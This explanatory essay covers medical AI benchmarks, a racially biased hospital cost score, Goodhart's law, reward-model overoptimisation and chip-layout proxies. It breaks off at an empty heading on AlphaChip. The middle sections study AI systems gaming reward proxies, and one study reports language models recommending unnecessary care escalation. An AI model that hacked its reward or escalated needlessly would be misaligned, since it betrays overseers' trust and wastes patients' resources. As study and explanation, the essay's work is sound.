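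That version had three main scores. Safety fell with harmful errors of omission or commission, Completeness measured how many of the appropriate actions a system recommended, and Restraint measured how well it avoided actions of doubtful value. A system could easily score well on Restraint by recommending very little, but this lowered its Completeness, and also its Safety if a missing action was important. A system that listed everything a doctor might do would score well on Completeness but poorly on Restraint. Precision and recall, which replaced these scores in 2026, involve much the same trade-off.

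Safety correlated only modestly with two popular measures of general ability: LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be safer, but a hospital could not safely choose a model by its position in a general ranking. Some of the weakness of the correlation may be noise, since a score based on 100 cases is imprecise, but a science exam is also unlikely to test whether a model remembers to arrange follow-up.

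The models' recommendations also depended on details that should not have mattered. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that would not affect the correct advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model scored worse on these 1,000 variants, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models'. When the researchers reworded the prompt to ask for a complete plan, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools' developers had already tuned their instructions.

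Other research has found models that recommend too much care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared physicians' and language models' yes-or-no decisions on whether a patient could manage at home, needed a clinic visit or needed medical resources such as tests. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on average, but most of the models escalated care unnecessarily more often than the physicians did. The models tested, which also included Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, are now old. But this finding and NOHARM's could both be true of a single model, because it can send too many people to the clinic and still fail to recommend the test they need there.

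### Models that check one another

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by having models review plans. In the three arrangements they used, a model revised its own answer, one model revised another's, or a final model combined several models' separate answers. They tested combinations of three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The gains from adding models depended on having a strong model do the final review, and a badly ordered team could do worse than a single model. When the researchers held the final reviewer and team size constant, results were 2.6 percentage points better on average if the reviewer checked another model's work rather than its own. This is probably because models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes, so one can supply what another left out, but a review cannot correct an omission that all the models share.

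### Comparison with physicians

In the December 2025 version, the best model scored higher on Safety than generalist physicians did. This matters because generalists are the doctors who would ask for such advice. It is weaker evidence that the model had matched specialists, because every case began as a question that a primary-care doctor had found difficult enough to send to someone else.

The physicians who wrote the answer key also had an easier task than anyone who took the test, because they rated actions that someone had already listed for them. It is easier to recognise that a blood test is necessary than to remember it while writing a plan. Their three ratings fell within two points of one another for 95.5% of the actions that counted as appropriate or inappropriate, which suggests strong agreement, but a specialist writing plans from scratch would presumably omit some things too.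 The study tested only generalists, so it gives no estimate of how many.

For the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions, in an order that the researchers varied:

- with web searches and standard references but no AI;
- with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4;
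- with any resource they liked, including commercial AI tools.

Physicians produced 606 plans, which the researchers scored in the same way as the models' plans. Physicians scored modestly higher in the two conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but even with help they scored below the leading models working alone.

Some physicians never used the AI they were offered. The difference in scores was larger when plans were compared by whether the physician had used AI, but this comparison is not randomised. Better doctors may have been more willing to consult the AI, or doctors may have consulted it more on some kinds of case than on others. Physicians who used the provided chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and sending more did not predict a better score.

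The chat records show that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. They also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, because the additional good advice would have outweighed any bad advice.

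The physicians were not necessarily wrong to leave so much out. Some may have read the answer carelessly, and others may have considered a suggestion and rejected it, or thought it too obvious to write down. The scoring counts all of these as omissions. The instructions asked for complete plans, but nobody was going to treat a patient from them, so the physicians had less reason than usual to be thorough.

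The answer key may also have helped the models. Language models had suggested the possible actions, and recommendations that matched nothing on the list did not count towards the score, so a physician would get no credit for a good but unusual idea that the models had missed. Wu and colleagues recognised that using general models for the lists and the grading could favour general models. They note that the specialised clinical tools still scored higher, and that graders from Anthropic and Google both rated OpenAI's models highest. These results ease the concern about favouritism between AI systems more than the concern about a bias towards AI systems over people.

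### Potential harm and actual harm

No patient received any of the advice in the benchmark. A severe error is one that three physicians thought could do severe harm, and Wu and colleagues caution against reading the percentages as rates of real events. An omission would hurt someone only if the doctor followed the plan without noticing the gap, nobody else caught it later, and the patient turned out to need the missing action.

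All the cases came from one medical centre, and most of the experts who rated the actions were specialists used to academic hospitals. Doctors elsewhere may have good reasons to order fewer tests or refer fewer patients. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to emergencies, hospital wards or simple visits to a family doctor. The raters also ignored cost, as the RAND/UCLA method requires, so a model loses little by ordering useless but harmless tests, although patients and insurers would care about the expense.

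### Weighing treatments after the diagnosis

In the Athens study of acute heart failure, Zakynthinos and colleagues told the AI systems the diagnosis before asking about treatment, so misdiagnosis cannot explain the systems' low kappas with the physicians on treatment. The best system had already done well at diagnosis, distinguishing heart failure from other causes of breathlessness with 86.5% accuracy and a kappa of 0.73.

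*Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a team of cancer specialists in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. The model received written summaries of 86 patients and made eight decisions about each. It matched the team on 625 of 688 decisions, or 90.8%. Agreement was 100% for hormone therapy, radiotherapy and targeted drugs, but 87% for the type of breast surgery, 83% for techniques that reshape the breast and 80% for reconstruction.

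The study suggests that GPT-5.5 is excellent at following guidelines and weaker at individual judgement, but its design exaggerates the contrast. For surgery, the researchers compared the model's recommendations with the operations surgeons had actually performed. For drugs and radiotherapy, they took the reference answer from international guidelines and had the coordinating surgeon confirm it. They had also told the model to follow guidelines, so they were largely comparing its drug and radiotherapy recommendations with the guidelines it had been told to follow.

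The surgical disagreements may not be mistakes either. Reconstruction depends on the woman's wishes, the surgeon's skills and the breast's appearance, and the summaries contained little of this information. Dindelegan and colleagues warn against treating a departure from the team's recommendation as an error.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports that models agreed with a specialist team about 60% to 70% of the time on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The team had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with it 72% of the time. The models' moderate agreement is therefore weak evidence that they were weighing treatments as the team did.

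In a much larger study, *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the records of 13,614 Koreans with liver cancer, including how long they lived. They gave three models, all now outdated, a spreadsheet of patients and the guidelines from the time of diagnosis, and asked for the single best treatment for each patient. The models' choices matched the treatment patients had received in only 27% to 33% of cases.

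Doctors and models both relied most on the cancer's stage. Doctors then gave more weight to how well the liver was working, and the models to the tumour. In early-stage disease, ChatGPT recommended surgery for 843 patients whose doctors had blocked the tumour's blood supply and another 839 whose doctors had destroyed it with heat. Surgery offers a chance of a cure but is dangerous for someone with a failing liver. In advanced disease, the models often followed the guidelines and recommended a drug that treats the whole body, or care for symptoms only, for patients whose doctors had treated the tumour directly.

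Survival data at first seem to support the models' choices for early cancers and the doctors' choices for advanced ones. After adjustment for other recorded differences, early-stage patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's choice had a death rate about 26% lower than other early-stage patients. Among patients with advanced disease, the death rate was 65% higher for those whose treatment matched.

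But the patients whose treatment matched the models' recommendations were different to begin with. In early-stage disease they had healthier livers, which is probably why their doctors had been willing to operate. In advanced disease they had weaker livers, and the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of them, compared with 24% of the other patients. The researchers adjusted for such differences in several ways, and the pattern persisted each time. They could not adjust for factors missing from the registry, including the tumour's exact position and what the patient wanted. The study is therefore better evidence about why doctors and models disagreed than about which of them was right.

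Patients' wishes are central to Andrew Parsons's argument in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*. Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia who studies how doctors choose treatments, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment despite the risk of incontinence. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, and his doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons considers both decisions right, so a benchmark with one correct answer would mark one of them wrong.

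NOHARM avoids the simplest form of this problem by listing acceptable alternatives and leaving a middle range for uncertain actions. Experts must still decide how far a patient's wishes should count. In the melanoma case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave weight to the woman's wish to continue treatment, and Wu and colleagues considered its answer the weaker one.

A language model might still advise the two men in Parsons's example well if someone told it about the heart failure and it asked how each man feels about waiting. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a further objection from Parsons and Adam Rodman of Harvard, a senior author of the NOHARM study. They argue that someone must answer for a decision to depart from standard advice, and that a doctor who will have to do so weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".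 This is a good reason to keep a doctor responsible for the decision, but a weaker reason to expect the doctor's choice to be better, since a person who fears blame may also order unnecessary tests or avoid a risk that the patient would have accepted.

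## Why does a system trained on a proxy drift from the real goal?

The experts behind the NOHARM benchmark rated care without regard to its cost, but some widely used scores in American healthcare use cost as a proxy for health. Health systems use these scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

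### A hospital score that predicted cost

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The scoring program took a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients at the 97th percentile or above for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

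The team also had the patients' medical records, so it could compare the scores with health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to get a diagnosis. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

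Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have reproduced this difference. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to possible causes other than lack of insurance, including transport, childcare, mistrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

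Cost was still a reasonable proxy to try, because the programmes exist partly to save money and sicker people generally cost more. To find out how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new scores on the same patients, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each score.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
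|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three scores predicted the others' outcomes fairly well, so a developer who checked only predictive accuracy could have defended any of them. But the Black share of the group was nearly twice as high with the last score as with the first.

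The company that made the original score repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the company and the researchers replaced predicted cost with a mixture of predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. They tested this change only on stored data, but the researchers hoped it would lead to a better product.

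Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors may not be entirely responsible. But a researcher who had measured only the gap between the score and the doctors' decisions might have found it small and been reassured.

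In late 2019 New York State officials asked UnitedHealth Group, which sold the score as Impact Pro, to show that it did not discriminate, according to the civil liberties group NYCLU. Such scores remain common. Researchers at the University of Minnesota analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. While 61% had checked their models for accuracy, only 44% had done so for bias. Identifying high-risk outpatients was among the most common uses, at 79%, according to the university's School of Public Health.

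Some developers have changed the target. UC Davis Health (2025) described a model meant to find patients whose problems could be treated before they led to an emergency visit or hospital stay, a target close to the "avoidable cost" row in the table. The law has also changed. A 2024 federal rule prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating by race through "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) reports that courts later struck down key provisions of the rule but left other requirements in place.

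### Goodhart's law

The hospital score misled without anyone manipulating it, but other proxies work well until someone tries hard to raise them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the modern version and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

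This covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

**Regressional** drift occurs because a high score partly reflects luck or measurement error. An investor who picks last year's best-performing fund selects for luck as well as the manager's skill. The fund will probably do less well this year, though it may still beat the average.

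In the **extremal** case, the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. An engineer who used it to estimate storm damage would make the largest mistakes in the worst storms.

A system can drift from the real goal when the proxy is correlated with the goal but has no causal effect on it. For example, fever often accompanies infection, but a doctor can bring down a fever with paracetamol without curing the infection.

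In the **adversarial** case, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Similarly, if hospitals received extra help under the improved hospital score for patients with more recorded conditions, they would have a reason to record more conditions.

Regressional error is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but it is the easiest to allow for, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy the scores are can adjust the high ones downward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal can change sharply as a system gets better at optimising.

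### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose an option's score equals its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero with equal spread. If an option scores 4, its expected true value is only 2, because the value and the error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for normally distributed values and errors. When both average zero, it becomes

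expected true value = score × Var(value)/(Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the spread. If the error has three times the variance of the value, an option scoring 4 has an expected true value of 1.

Under these assumptions, the expected true value always rises with the score. In the first example, an option scoring 4 is worth 2 on average and one scoring 6 is worth 3, so choosing the highest score is still the best policy, even though the chosen option's true value will usually be lower than its score. But a higher score can mean a lower expected value if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose another option scores only 3, but on a more careful test whose error variance is a quarter of the variance of the true values. Its expected value is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, which is more than the 2 expected from the option scoring 4. An expert who knew how the scores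 were produced could reasonably prefer the option scoring 3, while a system that ranked by score would prefer the one scoring 4.

Rare but enormous errors can do more damage. A program might score options perfectly except that a bug adds 10 points to one option in every thousand. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 4 is almost certainly as good as it looks, because a true value of 4 is unusual but far more likely than a true value of −6 together with the bug. A true value of 10 almost never occurs, so an option that scores 10 is almost certainly an average one affected by the bug, and worse than the option that scores 4.

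A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered a selector that accepts only options with proxy scores above a steadily rising cut-off. They proved that if the errors in those scores are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true values, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options, which is no better than choosing at random. If the errors are independent of the true values and have light enough tails, the expected true value instead keeps rising without limit, provided that the true values have no upper limit.

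Optimising a proxy can give worse results than random choice on some measures. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the proxy score and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options when the proxy's errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the goal. In the same model, normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

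Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small open-source reward models. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors. Their reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of true quality, which they thought was probably not the case in practice.

### Goals that leave something out

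A proxy can also fail without any measurement error, because it omits something people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Since the last two are hard to measure, they tell the system to maximise the sum of the first two.

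Users' attention and the space on a page are limited, so the system cannot raise all four quantities at once. The researchers represent this limit by requiring the squares of the quantities to sum to at most 100. The table shows how such a system changes from an invented starting point, under the simplifying assumptions that it treats the two measured goals alike and no quantity can fall below zero.

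| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system gains a lot of revenue and engagement by giving up a little diversity and well-being, which is worthwhile. Later it gives up much more of them for very little gain. Between the third and fourth rows, the proxy rises by about 0.1 while the total falls by almost 2.

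Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits part of what people value will eventually push the total below any level one cares to name. It makes no difference which goals the designers leave out or what method the system uses. The main conditions are:

- People want more of every quantity, and all the quantities compete for a limited resource.
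- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain is worth less or costs more.
- At least one omitted quantity can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.

The third condition fails in the table because no value can fall below zero, which limits the loss. Real cases often have limits too. The target of Lozhkina and colleagues' diabetes system left out cost and side effects, but a doctor can refuse to prescribe a drug and a patient can stop taking it. The proof also assumes that people never change the proxy and that the system can sacrifice whatever the proxy omits. It is best read as a warning about unsupervised optimisation, since a doctor who reviews each recommendation may stop the process well before the bottom row.

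A system can also drift from the real goal when the proxy rewards an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can either reach its final goal or remain at a step on the way there. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the system must then spend a long time elsewhere before it can collect any more. Suppose the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for every moment spent at the intermediate step. If a full trip to the goal and back takes more than 20 moments, the system collects more reward by staying at that step. Similarly, a medical system rewarded for ordering useful tests could keep testing when it should start treatment.

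### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how this kind of decline develops in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

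The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to train the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the output had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

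If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the improvement in the gold score, the curves were approximately

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly that improvement wears off. Both values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 answers per question. Beyond that, choosing from more answers raises the proxy score but makes the chosen answer worse.

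Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000. They found that larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before quality declined. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

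Regressional error cannot explain the fall, because in the simple normal model the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

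The experiment's "true" goal was itself a model, so the experiment could not capture mistakes by human raters or differences between what they chose and what they wanted. The language models came from the GPT-3 family and were too weak to deliberately exploit a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

Later research largely supports this pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the basic experiment with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data, which the earlier study had left unclear.

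They first proved a limit in a simplified setting where the quality of answers is normally distributed with spread σ:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can at most help find the best relevant one among them, and the best of N normal values is only about σ√(2 log N) above average.

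The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is much smaller than the data term, the developer misses possible improvement. If K is much larger, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and may do harm. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. It also implies that extra data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%. But these results, like the 2022 ones, concern agreement with another model rather than with people.

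Performance on the real goal doesn't always rise and then fall as a system optimises a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that identifies three other patterns under different conditions: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The effect depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects. For instance, a reward model that gives every answer exactly three points too many is inaccurate, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

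Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can achieve an enormous average score while barely changing its original behaviour, by producing a hugely overrated answer slightly more often. If one answer in 10,000 receives a million undeserved points, the average score rises by 100, although the other 9,999 answers are no better. They didn't find this in the reward models they tested, and they thought ordinary training would more likely produce different behaviour.

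### Telling a bad proxy from an overused one

The hospital score was wrong from the start. Patients with equal scores already differed in illness in ordinary records, even though nobody was trying to raise their predicted costs. Predicting cost more accurately would not have removed this difference, but predicting a different outcome removed much of it. With Gao and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, a higher proxy score went with a higher gold score on typical answers, and the relationship broke down only after a lot of optimisation.

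A researcher can detect the first fault by comparing the proxy with the real goal, or a better measure of it, on existing cases. This doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method on health insurance claims like those in Obermeyer and colleagues' study and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to show which outcome would produce the least bias.

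A proxy that fails only when it is optimised can pass the same test, because existing cases may not include the unusual options that optimisation will find. To detect this fault, the researcher has to optimise the proxy first and then check the real goal again. A single proxy can have both faults, as with wiring length in chip design and unit tests in software.

Experts who can see the real goal should disagree with a system even on routine cases if its proxy was wrong from the start. If the proxy fails only under optimisation pressure, they may agree with the system on nearly all routine cases and disagree mainly about the options it rates highest. A reward model that picks the same answer as experts in 90% of ordinary pairs could still be wrong about the answers it scores highest, and training makes those answers more common.

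## Do chip layouts that score well make good chips?

Chip designers can find out whether a proxy served the real goal much sooner than is possible in medicine, where it can take years. Software can take a layout through the remaining design stages and calculate how the finished chip would perform. Researchers have used such software to test wirelength, the proxy that most layout programs minimise, and to compare a learned system's layouts with those of human experts.

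A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memories, and far more small logic gates called standard cells. A modern chip may have thousands of macros and millions of cells (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *BBOPlace-Bench*). Deciding where the macros go, called macro placement, usually comes first, and a poor arrangement can leave too little room for the cells and wires. Software then places the cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routes the wires.

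Designers can reliably judge a layout's power use, timing and area only at the end of this process. They measure timing by slack, which is how long before its deadline a signal arrives, and is negative if the signal is late. The worst slack is the lowest slack of any signal, and the total negative slack is the sum of all the negative slacks.

### Why designers use wirelength

A layout program may try thousands of arrangements, and taking each one through the full process would be far too slow. In *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026), the process took an average of 3.7 hours per layout for ten fairly small circuits. At that rate, checking 2,000 layouts one after another would take about ten months. A single run for a realistic commercial design can take weeks.

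Wirelength is much quicker to estimate. A net is a set of connection points, or pins, that a wire must join. Its half-perimeter wirelength is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all its pins. Suppose a net joins pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6) on a grid. The rectangle is 3 units wide and 5 high, so the half-perimeter wirelength is 8. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so joining these pins takes at least 8 units of wire. Moving the third pin's block so that the pin sits at (3, 3) would reduce the half-perimeter wirelength to 3 + 2 = 5.

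A layout's score is the sum over all its nets. Some programs count only the macros so they can score a layout before placing any cells.

The sum of net lengths gives every net equal weight, although delay matters more for some signals than for others. Suppose a move shortens one net by 10 units and lengthens another by 4. The total falls by 6, but the chip becomes slower if the first signal had time to spare and the second was already the latest on the chip.

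Google's method, later named AlphaChip, uses a broader proxy:

proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion.

Wirelength here is an average over the nets, scaled to the size of the chip. Density is how full the most crowded tenth of the chip's grid squares are, and congestion is the demand for wiring space where it is highest. The weights γ and λ set how much extra wire is acceptable in return for spreading the blocks out. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that Google's published article set both weights to 0.01, while its released code used 1 for density and 0.5 for congestion. Google engineers advised them to use 0.5 for both. None of the three terms directly measures timing or power.

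### Testing the proxy on finished designs

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, introduced ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits with all the files needed to take a layout to the end of the design process. They tested six placement programs against the standard one in OpenROAD, a free suite of chip-design tools. They call all six AI-based, but only MaskPlace and ChiPFormer use reinforcement learning, while the others use more conventional search or optimisation. The table shows each program's results as multiples of OpenROAD's. Lower is better for every measure, including slack, where the figures compare lateness.

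| Program | Macro wirelength | Final wirelength | Power | Worst slack | Total negative slack | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.015 | 1.085 | 0.995 | 1.004 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.015 | 1.031 | 1.355 | 0.981 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.013 | 1.196 | 1.540 | 1.002 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.062 | 1.121 | 1.311 | 1.013 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.015 | 1.112 | 1.025 | 0.999 |
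| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.051 | 1.014 | 0.978 | 1.014 |

All six programs did worse than OpenROAD on power and worst slack. WireMask-EA reduced macro wirelength by 35%, but its finished designs had 10% more wire than OpenROAD's, slightly higher power use and area, and about the same total negative slack. MaskPlace had by far the worst macro wirelength of the six but the best timing.

Macro wirelength correlated only weakly with final wirelength and the other final measures. Chen and Han report that its correlation with worst slack was −0.08. Counting cells as well as macros gave a very good estimate of final wirelength, but even final wirelength was only weakly related to timing.

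AutoDMP's layout of Ariane, an open-source processor, had 17% less wire than OpenROAD's, a smaller area and lower power use, but its latest signal was about twice as late. Wang, Geng and colleagues explain that the software had added fewer buffers, small circuits that boost a signal along its way. Buffers take up space and use power, so adding fewer reduced area and power use but made the timing worse.

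Only eight of the benchmark's 20 circuits contain macros, so the comparison of macro placement covers at most eight designs.

Chen and Han later tested wirelength more directly. They took ten circuits with 10 to 132 macros, produced 20 layouts of each by varying the settings of one placement program, and completed the design process for all 200. They calculated the rank correlation between the final worst slack and several earlier estimates.

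| Estimate | Average correlation with final worst slack | Average time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | Under 1 minute |
| Timing before the clock network | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after approximate routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (by definition) | 3.7 hours |

Choosing among these layouts by wirelength gave no better timing than choosing at random. Even a direct estimate of timing was nearly useless before the clock network was in place. But all the layouts came from one competent program, so they were probably fairly similar in quality. Wirelength might still distinguish a sensible layout from a terrible one, but the study did not test this.

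### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The system uses reinforcement learning to place the macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler program then arranges groups of cells around them, and the system is rewarded for a low proxy cost. Google first pre-trains the system on other chip blocks so that it can apply what it has learned to a new one.

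Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results. Google had released much of its code but not all of it, so they had to work out how the system calculated the proxy cost. They compared the system with commercial software, with simulated annealing and with layouts by experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and their own university. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as it goes on. Both the experts and simulated annealing did better than Google's system.

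In 2024 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov published a critique that drew on this assessment and an unpublished Google study that also found simulated annealing did better. Markov alleged cherry-picking and misreporting in the *Nature* article, among other faults.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, deny any misconduct. They say that Markov did not disclose having co-written the unpublished study, and that a committee at Google had found its conclusions unsupported by its data. *Nature* investigated the article and published an addendum rather than a correction. Their main objections to the San Diego assessment concern how the team ran AlphaChip:

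- The team did no pre-training. Google had found that without it the system took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained version achieved in six.
- It used 26 processes to collect training experience, compared with Google's 512, and half as many graphics processors.
- It stopped training too early on at least four of the six test cases.
- It used older manufacturing processes, labelled 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's chips used processes below 7.

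These were reasonable objections, especially the first, since learning from earlier chips is AlphaChip's main advantage over simulated annealing. Goldie and colleagues also reported a blind comparison from May 2020. Google's engineers ranked layouts for 20 blocks of its TPU chips, which run AI programs, by final quality rather than proxy cost. AlphaChip's layouts came first most often, followed by those of human experts and then commercial software. Google has since used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of these chips, with 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third.

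Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, co-developed RePlAce, a program that Google said AlphaChip had outperformed.

### The second San Diego assessment

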